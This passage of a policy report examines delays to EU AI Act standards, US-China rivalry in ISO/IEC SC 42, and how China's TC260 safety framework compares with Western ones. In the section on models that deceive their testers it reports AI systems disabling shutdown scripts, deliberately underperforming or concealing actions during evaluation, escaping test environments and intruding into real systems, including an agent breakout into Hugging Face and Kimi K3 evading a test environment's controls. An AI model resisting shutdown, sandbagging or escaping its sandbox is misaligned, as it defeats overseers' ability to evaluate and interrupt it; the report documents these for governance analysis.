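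| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| June 2025 | With the first deadline already past, the Commission sets a new one of 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC, having missed that too, adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the duties that the standards support |
| October 2026 | The first of the standards gains legal effect |

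The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems. The Commission announced on 19 October that it had listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Companies that follow a listed standard are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The listing came 18 months after the original deadline, and the rest of the standards were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

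Officials have blamed the difficulty of the work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) justified the second deadline by calling the subjects "technically complex and novel". JTC 21's secretariat gave national officials a fuller explanation that September, in slides included in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The standards were the first of their kind, consensus among so many interests took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. The last two reasons closely match what Roberts and Ziosi heard about international standards.

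Adam Leon Smith adds in his newsletter that the standards bodies had limited resources and that the Commission wanted standards on some subjects that had no established practice. He also points out that the EU has often waited a long time for standards. The revision of one cement standard has been under way for more than a decade, and cement has no obvious connection to competition with China.

The Commission probably added to the work when it decided that CEN and CENELEC should not base their standards on ISO or IEC ones unless these were compatible with the Act and the EU's values. JTC 21 therefore couldn't simply adopt what SC 42 had already finished. This is a kind of competition over content, but its purpose was to make the standards fit European law, and it had little to do with China in particular.

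EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 are worth comparing because both cover how a company manages its AI work. SC 42, where China and the United States both vote, took at most 38 months from approving the project plan to publishing 42001. The European standard took about 41 months from the Commission's request, but the EU was still negotiating the Act for the first part of that time. The standard was listed 27 months after the final Act was published. Europe was slightly slower than SC 42 or somewhat faster, depending on the starting point, and neither comparison shows much sign that China's vote slowed SC 42 down. One pair of standards can't prove that it didn't, however, and rivals have less to fight over in a management standard than in a limit on what models may do.

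Europe is also an imperfect example of standard-setting without China. Hennessy and Mügge (2026) note in *European standardization in flux* that the private bodies working out the details of the Act include representatives of large American technology companies and Chinese conglomerates. JTC 21 has more than 1,000 experts, the most of any CEN-CENELEC technical committee, and some of them also work in SC 42. Campaigners complain that big technology companies have taken over the process, so the committee has plenty of conflict even without a Chinese vote.

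Official explanations may leave out some of that conflict. Most of the ten people Hennessy and Mügge interviewed would speak freely only off the record. Standards work is usually confidential, and the political importance of AI had made people even more cautious. Blaming a particular country or company would also cause offence, so officials have a reason to say instead that the subject is complex.

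### What the delay cost Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as certain biometric systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Lawmakers' reasons included late standards and the late appointment of national authorities, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Slow agreement on standards therefore helped delay legal protection by 12 to 16 months.

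The Commission originally proposed to start the duties once the standards and other support were ready. The final law sets fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. If a law waits for a standard, a company or government that dislikes the law can gain by prolonging the drafting. With a fixed date, a company that delays the standard may only make its own compliance harder.

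CEN and CENELEC also tried to speed up the work, which meant somewhat less scrutiny. Under the plan described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its public enquiry, the bodies could publish it without the usual final vote and address any comments in the next version. They had already put off new AI projects outside the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

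The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The news service MLex, in *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025), also reported opposition among key people involved. Their concern is reasonable, because a flaw spotted during the enquiry may remain in a standard with legal effect. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had adopted these measures in October 2025. When JTC 21 met in Copenhagen a month later, the Commission pressed it for what CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue standards".

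None of these standards is specifically for frontier models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models and instead pointed developers to a code of practice. A European standard on dangerous capabilities would have even less established practice to build on than the standards that are already late.

### The thin evidence from SC 42

There is little public evidence that rivalry has delayed any particular SC 42 text, partly because the committee's votes and most of its working papers are private. The Chinese-led guideline on generative AI risks reached committee consultation almost nine months late, without public explanation. American objections, the difficulty of the subject or an overworked project leader could have caused the delay. The European standards, which had no Chinese leader, were delayed considerably longer.

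In the most relevant academic study, *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (2023), von Ingersleben-Seip found that American and Chinese technical experts readily work together on technical AI standards in transnational standards bodies, but that governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards in international organisations. Von Ingersleben-Seip attributes the difference to the organisation's membership, the issue, and how the participants' interests fit together. The study describes its evidence as preliminary, and it examines willingness to cooperate rather than how long a standard takes.

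A frontier safety standard would involve both technical and political work. Experts could discuss how many attempts a model should get in a test without raising questions of national policy. Deciding that a certain score means a developer must stop training is more political, because it could hold back a country's best laboratory. If von Ingersleben-Seip is right, a committee should make faster progress on the test than on the threshold, and governments would slow the committee most by taking a close interest in the technical part as well.

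Some routine cooperation has continued despite the rivalry. In September 2024, members of the American and Chinese committees that follow SC 42's parent, JTC 1, met online to compare how they run their work. ANSI hosted the meeting with the China Electronics Standardization Institute (ANSI, 2024). The members therefore have a way to talk before a dispute reaches a ballot, though discussing committee management doesn't show that they would agree on a contested draft.

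Better evidence probably exists in SC 42's files. A researcher with access could compare how long Chinese-led, American-led and other projects took, and check whether negative votes and repeated comments followed political lines. The comparison would have to control for subject matter, because a country that leads the hardest projects will seem to cause the most delay.

### When slow agreement is an advantage

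A slow process can prevent a committee from making a bad test the standard. Suppose SC 42 had quickly adopted a set of written questions as the standard test for biological misuse. Developers might later build models that do poorly on those questions but can guide someone through laboratory work. They could keep claiming compliance until the committee revised the test. A milder form of this problem has already come up in the work on bias. A 2024 ISO/IEC specification covers unwanted bias in systems that classify things or predict numbers, and Roberts and Ziosi question how well it applies to language models.

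They propose that the traditional bodies should standardise well-established, or "trailing-edge", problems rather than frontier ones. ISO and IEC would write general rules for processes and management, while faster institutions, such as industry consortia and government AI institutes, would write the detailed technical specifications. For example, a standard might require a developer to evaluate its models, and the developer could use benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium.

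Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. First, new organisations could replace the traditional bodies, as happened when the Internet Engineering Task Force prevailed over ISO in setting internet standards. But companies already wanted common internet standards, whereas safety standards usually need outside pressure, and the traditional bodies at least have established ties to governments and certifiers. Second, ISO and IEC could make more use of their fast procedures, such as approving a specification written by an outside organisation. These procedures are still slow compared with AI development, and their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its own preferences approved.

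The division of labour would make SC 42's delays less damaging, because an institute could update a test without another international ballot. It would also shift part of the rivalry to the institutes. China and the United States might agree that developers must use a recognised test, then argue over whose institute can recognise it. If industry consortia write the details, companies may choose the tests for their own models. Roberts and Ziosi want closer links between the institutions partly to reduce this kind of shopping around for convenient rules.

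Delaying agreement is useful only if someone learns something in the meantime. A year of shared experiments might show which biological tests predict real danger, but arguing over which country should lead the project probably wouldn't. Hostile review falls between the two, since a suspicious delegate may find a flaw that friendlier colleagues missed.

The case for waiting is also much stronger for some parts of a frontier standard than for others. Experts still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities, so a slow decision on thresholds may be better than a quick one. But they don't need a scientific breakthrough to define a reportable incident or decide which test records a developer should keep. If rivalry delayed those rules by a year, the extra time would do little to improve them.

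## How China's AI safety framework compares with Western ones

An international committee could agree on incident reports and test records faster if China, the United States and Europe already wanted similar rules. The best evidence of what Chinese officials want is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new version of it every September since 2024. Its list of the gravest dangers now looks much like a Western one. China's binding rules for companies have changed less and still mostly concern what a model tells the public.

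### Three versions in three years

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sorted risks into two groups. Inherent risks, such as biased training data or stolen parameters, come from the technology itself, while application risks come from how people use it. The second group already included models that help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and models that find and exploit software flaws. The last item on the list, under ethics, was a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from humans.

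The measures against weapons misuse were short and general, with no tests or numbers. They called for developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of their training sets, remove features that people might abuse, and get better at tracing what a system ends up doing.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the main changes. TC260 added a third group of risks, derivative risks, for wider effects on society such as job losses and energy use. It also introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on the setting where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. It reorganised the safety advice, which had addressed developers, providers and users separately, around the stages of a system's life. Geopolitechs'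 *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures such as the ability to restore an earlier version of a model.

The passage on losing control also became more specific. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), version 2.0 described an AI suddenly becoming more intelligent, then acquiring resources and copying itself. It also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

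TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 drafted the text with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator. The framework therefore probably reflects the thinking of both the regulator and engineers.

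The new version has separate headings for AI agents and robots. The dangers it lists for agents include stolen credentials, excessive permissions, misread goals, poisoned tools and corrupted memory. A nine-page annex sets out a framework for managing these risks. Another annex covers risk grading, which still depends on setting, intelligence and scale.

### Models that deceive their testers

Version 1.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* treated loss of control as a future possibility. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats several warning signs of loss of control as behaviour already observed. A model may exceed its permissions to finish a task, bypass safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 lists these with hallucination among the inherent risks, so it regards them as faults of the technology that can appear without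 a malicious user.

A box in the text cites industry reports of three kinds of case. In the first, some models kept working after an order to shut down by altering or disabling the shutdown script. In the second, models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable assessment. In the third, models broke out of an isolated test environment to raise their scores and intruded into real systems outside it. TC260 names no companies, but the third description fits an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that had escaped their environment broke into the model repository Hugging Face. TC260 concludes, as a Western safety researcher might, that such behaviour casts doubt on whether evaluations work and whether people can interrupt a model.

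The framework treats autonomous cyberattacks similarly. Version 1.0 covered people using AI to attack. Version 3.0 adds the case of an agent that breaks the rules to complete a legitimate task and forms the intention to attack by itself. TC260 says that in a severe case this could cause a widespread security incident without warning.

The principle on preventing loss of control now calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had used almost the same words at a conference in Shanghai two months earlier. The preface also warns that AI shows signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and manage.

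Another new passage calls for active study of consensus rules on catastrophic AI risks. This is the framework's clearest opening for an international standard on frontier AI, though it commits China only to studying the rules. In the same paragraph, TC260 calls innovation the first priority and preventing risk the starting point and the goal, so a reader could quote either phrase as evidence of China's real priority.

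### The comparison point by point

The three Western documents differ from one another almost as much as they differ from the Chinese one. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 as voluntary advice for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, applies only to models that pose the greatest risks. Each frontier safety framework covers only the developer that wrote it. The table's Chinese column includes the rules and standards that surround TC260's framework, because the framework itself is only guidance.

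| | China | NIST's AI RMF | EU code, safety chapter | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also political content, jobs and supplies of chips | General kinds of harm; a 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks, including weapons | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Mostly weapons, cyberattacks and AI autonomy |
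| Thresholds | Risk levels based on setting, intelligence and scale; numerical limits for generative AI services | None; each organisation sets its own tolerance | Tiers that the developer defines by measurable capability | Capability thresholds that the developer sets |
| Tests before release | Compulsory for many public services, mainly on content | Recommended | Required for the four named risks | Promised for the listed dangers |
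| Outside review | Third-party checks, with rechecks and spot checks by regulators | Independent assessors or staff who did not build the system | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | At some companies |
| Incident reporting | Four levels of severity; companies report significant incidents to regulators | Organisations inform those concerned | Deadlines that depend on severity, some as short as two days | At some companies |
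| Legal force | None for the framework; binding rules on public services | None | Voluntary, but a way to comply with binding law | None by themselves; California requires large developers to publish and follow one |

Every framework except NIST's original one names the same three extreme dangers. This agreement is less significant than it looks, because naming a danger is easy and similar labels can cover different risks. The European code covers harmful manipulation of human behaviour, while TC260's version 1.0 covers "cognitive warfare", with examples that include interference in other countries' internal affairs and social order, and AI that shapes public values. A Chinese regulator could treat a chatbot that praises multi-party elections as a risk of this kind, whereas a European one would look for deception or exploitation.

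The documents' methods differ most in how they set thresholds. Suppose a specialised model can design dangerous pathogens, and only 20 scientists use it. A capability threshold would apply once tests showed that the model had this ability, however few people had access. Under TC260's grading, high intelligence and a sensitive setting would raise the model's level, but its small scale of use could lower it. The Chinese method works better for a mediocre model that controls a city's power supply. Tests for dangerous capabilities would not flag that model, yet many people would suffer if it failed. A frontier safety standard needs capability thresholds, and China's grading would help it less.

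The European code also requires developers to include at least one tier describing capabilities that no current model has, and to estimate when they expect their models to exceed the highest tier those models have reached. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare the code with Chinese rules and consider these requirements useful for emergency planning because officials can prepare before a model arrives.

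China makes pre-release testing compulsory, but not for every model. The CAC's interim measures of August 2023 require companies to complete a security assessment and registration if they offer generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, Chinese legal scholars and experts from Alibaba and DeepSeek explained in *Science* that the country's rules exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models, and recommended a more cautious approach to frontier models. A developer could apparently run a dangerous model internally, or publish its weights, without this assessment.

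Some Western developers have started to cover internal use in their safety policies. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version of Google DeepMind's policy. Once a model reaches certain thresholds, the company reviews a safety case before external release or large-scale internal use (SiliconANGLE, 2025). But DeepMind set this rule itself and can change it, whereas Chinese companies have no power to drop the CAC's assessment.

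China has the most ambitious plan for outside review, at least on paper. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a broadcast report on the new framework, a researcher at an institute that helped draft it describes a single system of company self-assessments, third-party checks, and rechecks and spot checks by the regulator. An official from a CAC technical centre admits in the same report that there is still no regular professional testing for safety guardrails, contaminated training data or backdoors in open-source components. If inspectors cannot yet test guardrails routinely, they are unlikely to be good at detecting a model that hides its abilities. The European code requires independent evaluators in most cases but exempts developers that have looked for qualified ones and found none.

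### Political content in the tests

The interim measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". They also cover discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and transparency, most of which would be familiar to a European regulator. In April 2025 China issued a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, that sets out how providers can meet these requirements. It covers 31 risks and sets numerical limits for the evaluation. The standard is not legally binding, but it describes what a service needs to pass a mandatory assessment, so few companies would ignore it.

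Content safety and catastrophic safety sometimes overlap, as when a filter stops a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas, but usually they don't. A model that refuses every question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests may still help someone grow a pathogen, and a test full of political questions would not reveal this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese measures mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophes.

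In July 2026 a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for generative AI. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. None of these refers to weapons or loss of control. The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654-2025 has the same number of risks in what look like the same five areas, so the centre has probably adopted the standard's list.

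Five months earlier, another institute under the same ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), had updated its own benchmark. AI Safety in China reports that the new version has a frontier safety dimension covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. The ministry's institutes have one test that includes frontier dangers and are building another that seems to leave them out. Regulators' choice between them will matter more than the preface to version 3.0.

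In a report summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. It still recommended long-term monitoring. The report predates the incidents that TC260 described in 2026, and CAICT may since have changed its assessment.

Politics affects American guidance too. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF. But an American developer can ignore the AI RMF and still release its model, while a Chinese company that fails on political content cannot lawfully offer the service to the public.

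These controls make it harder to turn the Chinese framework into an international standard, but how much harder depends on the document. A Western delegation could accept a Chinese procedure for recording tests without accepting the test questions, but it could not accept a general requirement to test for harmful content if China defined what was harmful. China's proposed ISO/IEC guideline on generative AI raises this problem because it refers to "mainstream social values".

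Content control may help in one way, because it has already given Chinese regulators a registration system, trained assessors and experience of rejecting products that don't comply. Adding a test for biological misuse to this system would be simpler than building a new system, as the United States would have to do at federal level. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument and recommend that regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risk.

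### Export controls as a safety risk

Both version 1.0 and version 3.0 list other countries' export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI. Neither names a country, but both obviously refer to American restrictions on chips. Version 1.0 warned that certain states could disrupt supplies of chips, software and tools. TC260 has since added services to that list and accused these states of exploiting a technological monopoly.

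This item belongs in a safety document in a narrow sense. If a hospital depends on an AI system and can no longer get replacement chips or security updates, patients may suffer. Western risk managers plan for similar failures by suppliers. But developers can't lift an export ban, which is a political decision for Washington, and American delegates would reject a standard that called their government's policy a safety hazard. The item is also selective. Version 1.0 instructs Chinese developers to respect export control requirements when they provide models abroad, and by October 2026 China had its own new AI export controls, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* analysed.

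This is the clearest case of rivalry changing the content of a safety document. The item probably does little harm to the rest of the document, since a committee could delete it without changing the passages on deception or cyberattacks. The greater risk is that it gives American officials a reason to dismiss the whole framework.

Rivalry may also have influenced how version 3.0 describes open and closed models. It criticises closed models because the vendor alone designs their safeguards, the rules are opaque, and outsiders have difficulty auditing them. This criticism suits Chinese companies, which compete with American ones partly by publishing their models' weights. But TC260 also criticises open models, because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can fix every copy once a flaw appears. Both criticisms are correct, though the second is inconvenient for Chinese companies.

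### Emergencies and incident reports

TC260's most practical document on incidents is a set of guidelines from September 2025 on emergency response for generative AI services. The guidelines divide incidents into four levels by the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale misinformation that threatens national security is in the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is in the second. Companies should prepare plans, hold drills, and monitor inputs and outputs. When an incident occurs, they should contain it by suspending or retraining the model if necessary, notify regulators if it is significant, and review what went wrong.

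The procedure would work for almost any emergency, but the examples cover a narrower range. Concordia AI found brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to other dangerous misuse or to loss of control. Version 3.0 describes cases in which a model breaks out of a test and attacks an outside system. Such a case would be awkward to classify because the guidelines apply to companies that provide a service, and the model might not be in service yet.

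Western rules put more weight on physical harm and give exact deadlines. Under the European code, a developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53 allows 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European code also says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

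These differences now matter for diplomacy. Before the US and Chinese leaders met in September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a proposed notification mechanism for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (Chan, 2026). After the meeting, the White House announced that the two governments would set up a communication channel for incidents. They will need a shared definition of an incident. If each side used its own, China might report a wave of political rumours when the United States expected reports of events such as a model escaping.

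### What Chinese companies have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including with red teaming and alignment checks. In July 2025, a newer body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, presented an updated version. Leading Chinese institutions had launched the association at the AI summit in France that February, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The updated version adds a promise to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five companies that had not signed the first version signed this one.

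Neither text requires a company to name a capability at which it would stop. The nearest Chinese equivalent to a frontier safety framework is a model framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable risk. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework recommends specific benchmarks for testing whether a model is near it. When a model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or release. Adoption is voluntary, and at the end of 2025 METR knew of no company in China with a published policy.

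It is hard to judge whether the signatories have kept their word. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities, but it did not publish the results. In November 2025 CAICT assessed 15 code-generating models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high risk. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a British government test environment. This doesn't prove that Moonshot broke a promise, because a model can pass an honest company's tests and still behave unexpectedly in someone else's, and American models have done much the same.

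Some companies have recently done more than sign commitments. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI reported that GLM-5.3 was released in stages, that ByteDance had created a safety department and that Kimi's developer had restricted the model's help with cyberattacks. But Concordia's monitoring of frontier models showed that safeguards against misuse were improving in the first quarter of the year while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold. The uneven progress on safeguards fits companies' incentives, because a company can be blamed at home for a cyberattack or an offensive answer this year, but nobody yet rewards it for preventing a model from escaping human control.

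Regulators have started to turn some principles into instructions. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that require agent developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and that leave final decisions to the user. SESEC reported that TC260 was also seeking experts for a national standard on grading AI applications. Sheehan and Singer had expected the framework to preview such standards. The framework remains voluntary, but a law professor quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) expects regulators to use it as a benchmark when supervising companies.

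### Convergence or a shared vocabulary

The case for real convergence rests on how the framework's text has changed. Between 2024 and 2026, loss of control went from the last item on a list to a governing principle, and its description grew more precise as evidence accumulated. Version 1.0 promised action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and version 3.0 adds threats to human survival. A government would seem to gain little at home by warning that models deceive their evaluators unless it believed the warning. American visitors have also noticed the change. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) went to China to discuss loss of control and described it as a common cause in *Ahead of Beijing*. In China Daily, a Chinese expert presented version 2.0 as a further step towards international norms.

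On the other reading, the two sides use the same words for different purposes. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a framework about *anquan* can treat pathogens and ideology as parts of one subject. "Control" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that people can switch a system off or that the state can decide what it produces. Events in September 2026 partly support this reading. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, recounts how China's foreign ministry dismissed American developers' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" in the same month that TC260 warned of self-improving AI. But Lee also points out that neither government agreed to slow anything down, and that the American president wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. China's refusal to slow down is therefore not evidence that it is less serious about safety than the United States.

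Different motives would not necessarily prevent a common rule. A party that wants to stay in power has its own reasons to fear AI that ignores orders, so it could accept the same shutdown test as a government worried about human extinction. Motives matter more when a rule needs interpretation, as with manipulation or harmful content. The two readings are therefore probably each right about different parts of the framework. Convergence is most believable for cyberattacks, weapons and models that escape control, and least believable for anything involving speech.

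So far the convergence is mainly in how the two sides describe risks. Several developments would show whether it goes deeper:

- TC260 could write a national standard with a test for a dangerous capability and a required response to a bad result. Its working group's priorities for 2026 include nothing of the kind.
- Regulators could hold back a politically acceptable Chinese model because it had failed such a test. This would be the strongest evidence, because it would cost China something in the race with the United States.
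- In SC 42, Chinese delegates could defend the passages on weapons and loss of control in the generative AI guideline even if other countries removed the phrase about social values. If they let the safety passages go and fought for the phrase, the second reading would look much better.
- Laboratories in both countries could test the same model and compare their verdicts. Agreement on a refusal to answer political questions would mean little, whereas agreement that a model had concealed its abilities would mean a great deal.
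- Either government could use the new channel to report an incident that embarrassed one of its own companies.

Western governments should have to pass the same tests before anyone credits them with more than good intentions. The European code comes closest to passing because a binding law backs it. The United States has no federal rule that would stop a model with dangerous biological abilities, so American and Chinese practice are similar on this point.

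## Whether Chinese experts are shut out of shared safety work

American and Chinese laboratories can compare their assessments of a model only if their experts can work together. No rule bars Chinese experts from the main international AI safety projects, and they take part in most of them. Technical contact between the two governments is much rarer.

Even without an outright ban, visa delays, legal caution and lack of money can keep experts away from a meeting that is formally open to them. Politicians can also decide that they don't want the contact, even if the rules allow it.

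### Where Chinese experts take part

| Project | Chinese participants | American participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National body with one vote; experts in working groups | National body with one vote; experts in working groups | Formal standards |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A nominee on the advisory panel, two senior advisers, one writer | Many researchers and several developers | Summary of the science, without policy recommendations |
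| Singapore Consensus 2026 | Five of 14 steering committee members; staff of companies and institutes | Researchers and staff of leading developers | Research priorities and practices for managing AI agents |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists, including one of the main conveners | Senior scientists | Joint statements on risks and red lines |

Only SC 42 writes formal standards. Committees can draw on the results of the other three projects, but those results bind nobody.

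The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated members of its advisory panel. Two of the 24 senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The 18 companies listed as reviewers of the text include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but no Chinese companies. The list doesn't show whether Chinese companies declined or were never invited.

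Chinese experts were better represented when scientists met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei as contributors, alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Government institutes from Britain, Japan and South Korea also sent people, but no US government body appears on the list.

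The steering committee included Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, and Chris Meserole, whose Frontier Model Forum has backed the American standards project on frontier risks. So people with influence over both countries' standards already meet. They took part as individuals, though, and could not commit TC260 or INCITS to anything.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are unofficial meetings of scientists that began in 2023. In Beijing in 2024, participants proposed red lines that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without permission and deceiving regulators. Yao is one of the main conveners, and Zhang has signed statements too. Both also sat on the Singapore steering committee, so much of this contact depends on a few well-known people. Foreign colleagues presumably trust them more as a result, but the contact would suffer if they retired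 or lost favour at home.

### Legal caution and political reluctance

Chinese experts are formally excluded mostly from groups of allied countries, such as the network of government AI institutes, which China has not joined. American trade law creates a less direct barrier. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which tests models and does safety research, is on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist. The listing doesn't forbid American researchers from talking to BAAI, but sharing software or technical data could break the rules, so a laboratory's lawyers may advise against a joint experiment. Singapore, however, has worked with BAAI on red teaming.

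Standards work may be legally easier than joint research. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note that the Biden administration created exemptions so that American companies could work with Chinese entities on standards. Two laboratories that informally tested a model together might not qualify.

The evidence on visas and travel money is limited. In 2023, Sheehan and Feldgoise recommended faster visas for foreign participants, which suggests that delays were a problem but does not show how many Chinese safety experts they kept away.

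Political reluctance is easier to document. Members of Congress have proposed restricting AI research with China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) reports that American officials, including those from the government's testing centre, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety experts, even at conferences both attended. Fear of China may not be the only reason. The Trump administration has also avoided the word "safety" with allies, so the absence of American officials in Singapore could reflect dislike of the subject.

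China has also been selective. It signed the declaration at Bletchley in 2023 but not the governments' statement at the Seoul summit in 2024. It has traditionally preferred to discuss AI at the United Nations, where it has more support.

### How safety ideas reached China without a joint standard

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the clearest example of foreign safety ideas taking hold in China. Its leaders describe it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) reconstructs its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

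They identify four people as central. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises China's cabinet. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and Zeng Yi studies AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All four had worked with foreign researchers or officials for years and could present the subject at home as a matter of China's standing abroad as well as its safety.

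Leading Chinese academics signed a statement in May 2023, organised by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That November, Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley, with Chinese officials present. Several Chinese groups then competed to become the national equivalent. A coalition launched in Paris in February 2025 spared the government from choosing among them. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two institutes under the industry ministry. Canada, France and India had organised their institutes similarly.

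CnAISDA's founding document refers to evaluation, research and standard setting, which closely match the tasks Britain had set for its own institute. The document also calls for closer cooperation between standards organisations. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warnings about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. This may be loose translation, but a standards committee would need to know which version China meant, because a warning could be issued without the test that a threshold requires.

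It is harder to establish that CnAISDA changed Chinese policy. In April 2025, two months after its launch, China's top leaders held a study session on AI and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. TC260 included nearly the same list in version 3.0 of its framework. Singer and colleagues see signs that CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. But TC260 had already described loss of control in 2024, before CnAISDA existed, and in 2021 the science ministry had called for AI to remain under human control. Xue chaired the advisory body behind the 2021 text, so individuals like him probably mattered more than CnAISDA itself.

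CnAISDA also had little capacity of its own. In June 2025 it appeared to have no dedicated staff, research team or budget, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its exact relationship with the government was unclear. It did not test models, though some of its members did. Asia Society found a year later that CnAISDA itself still did no testing.

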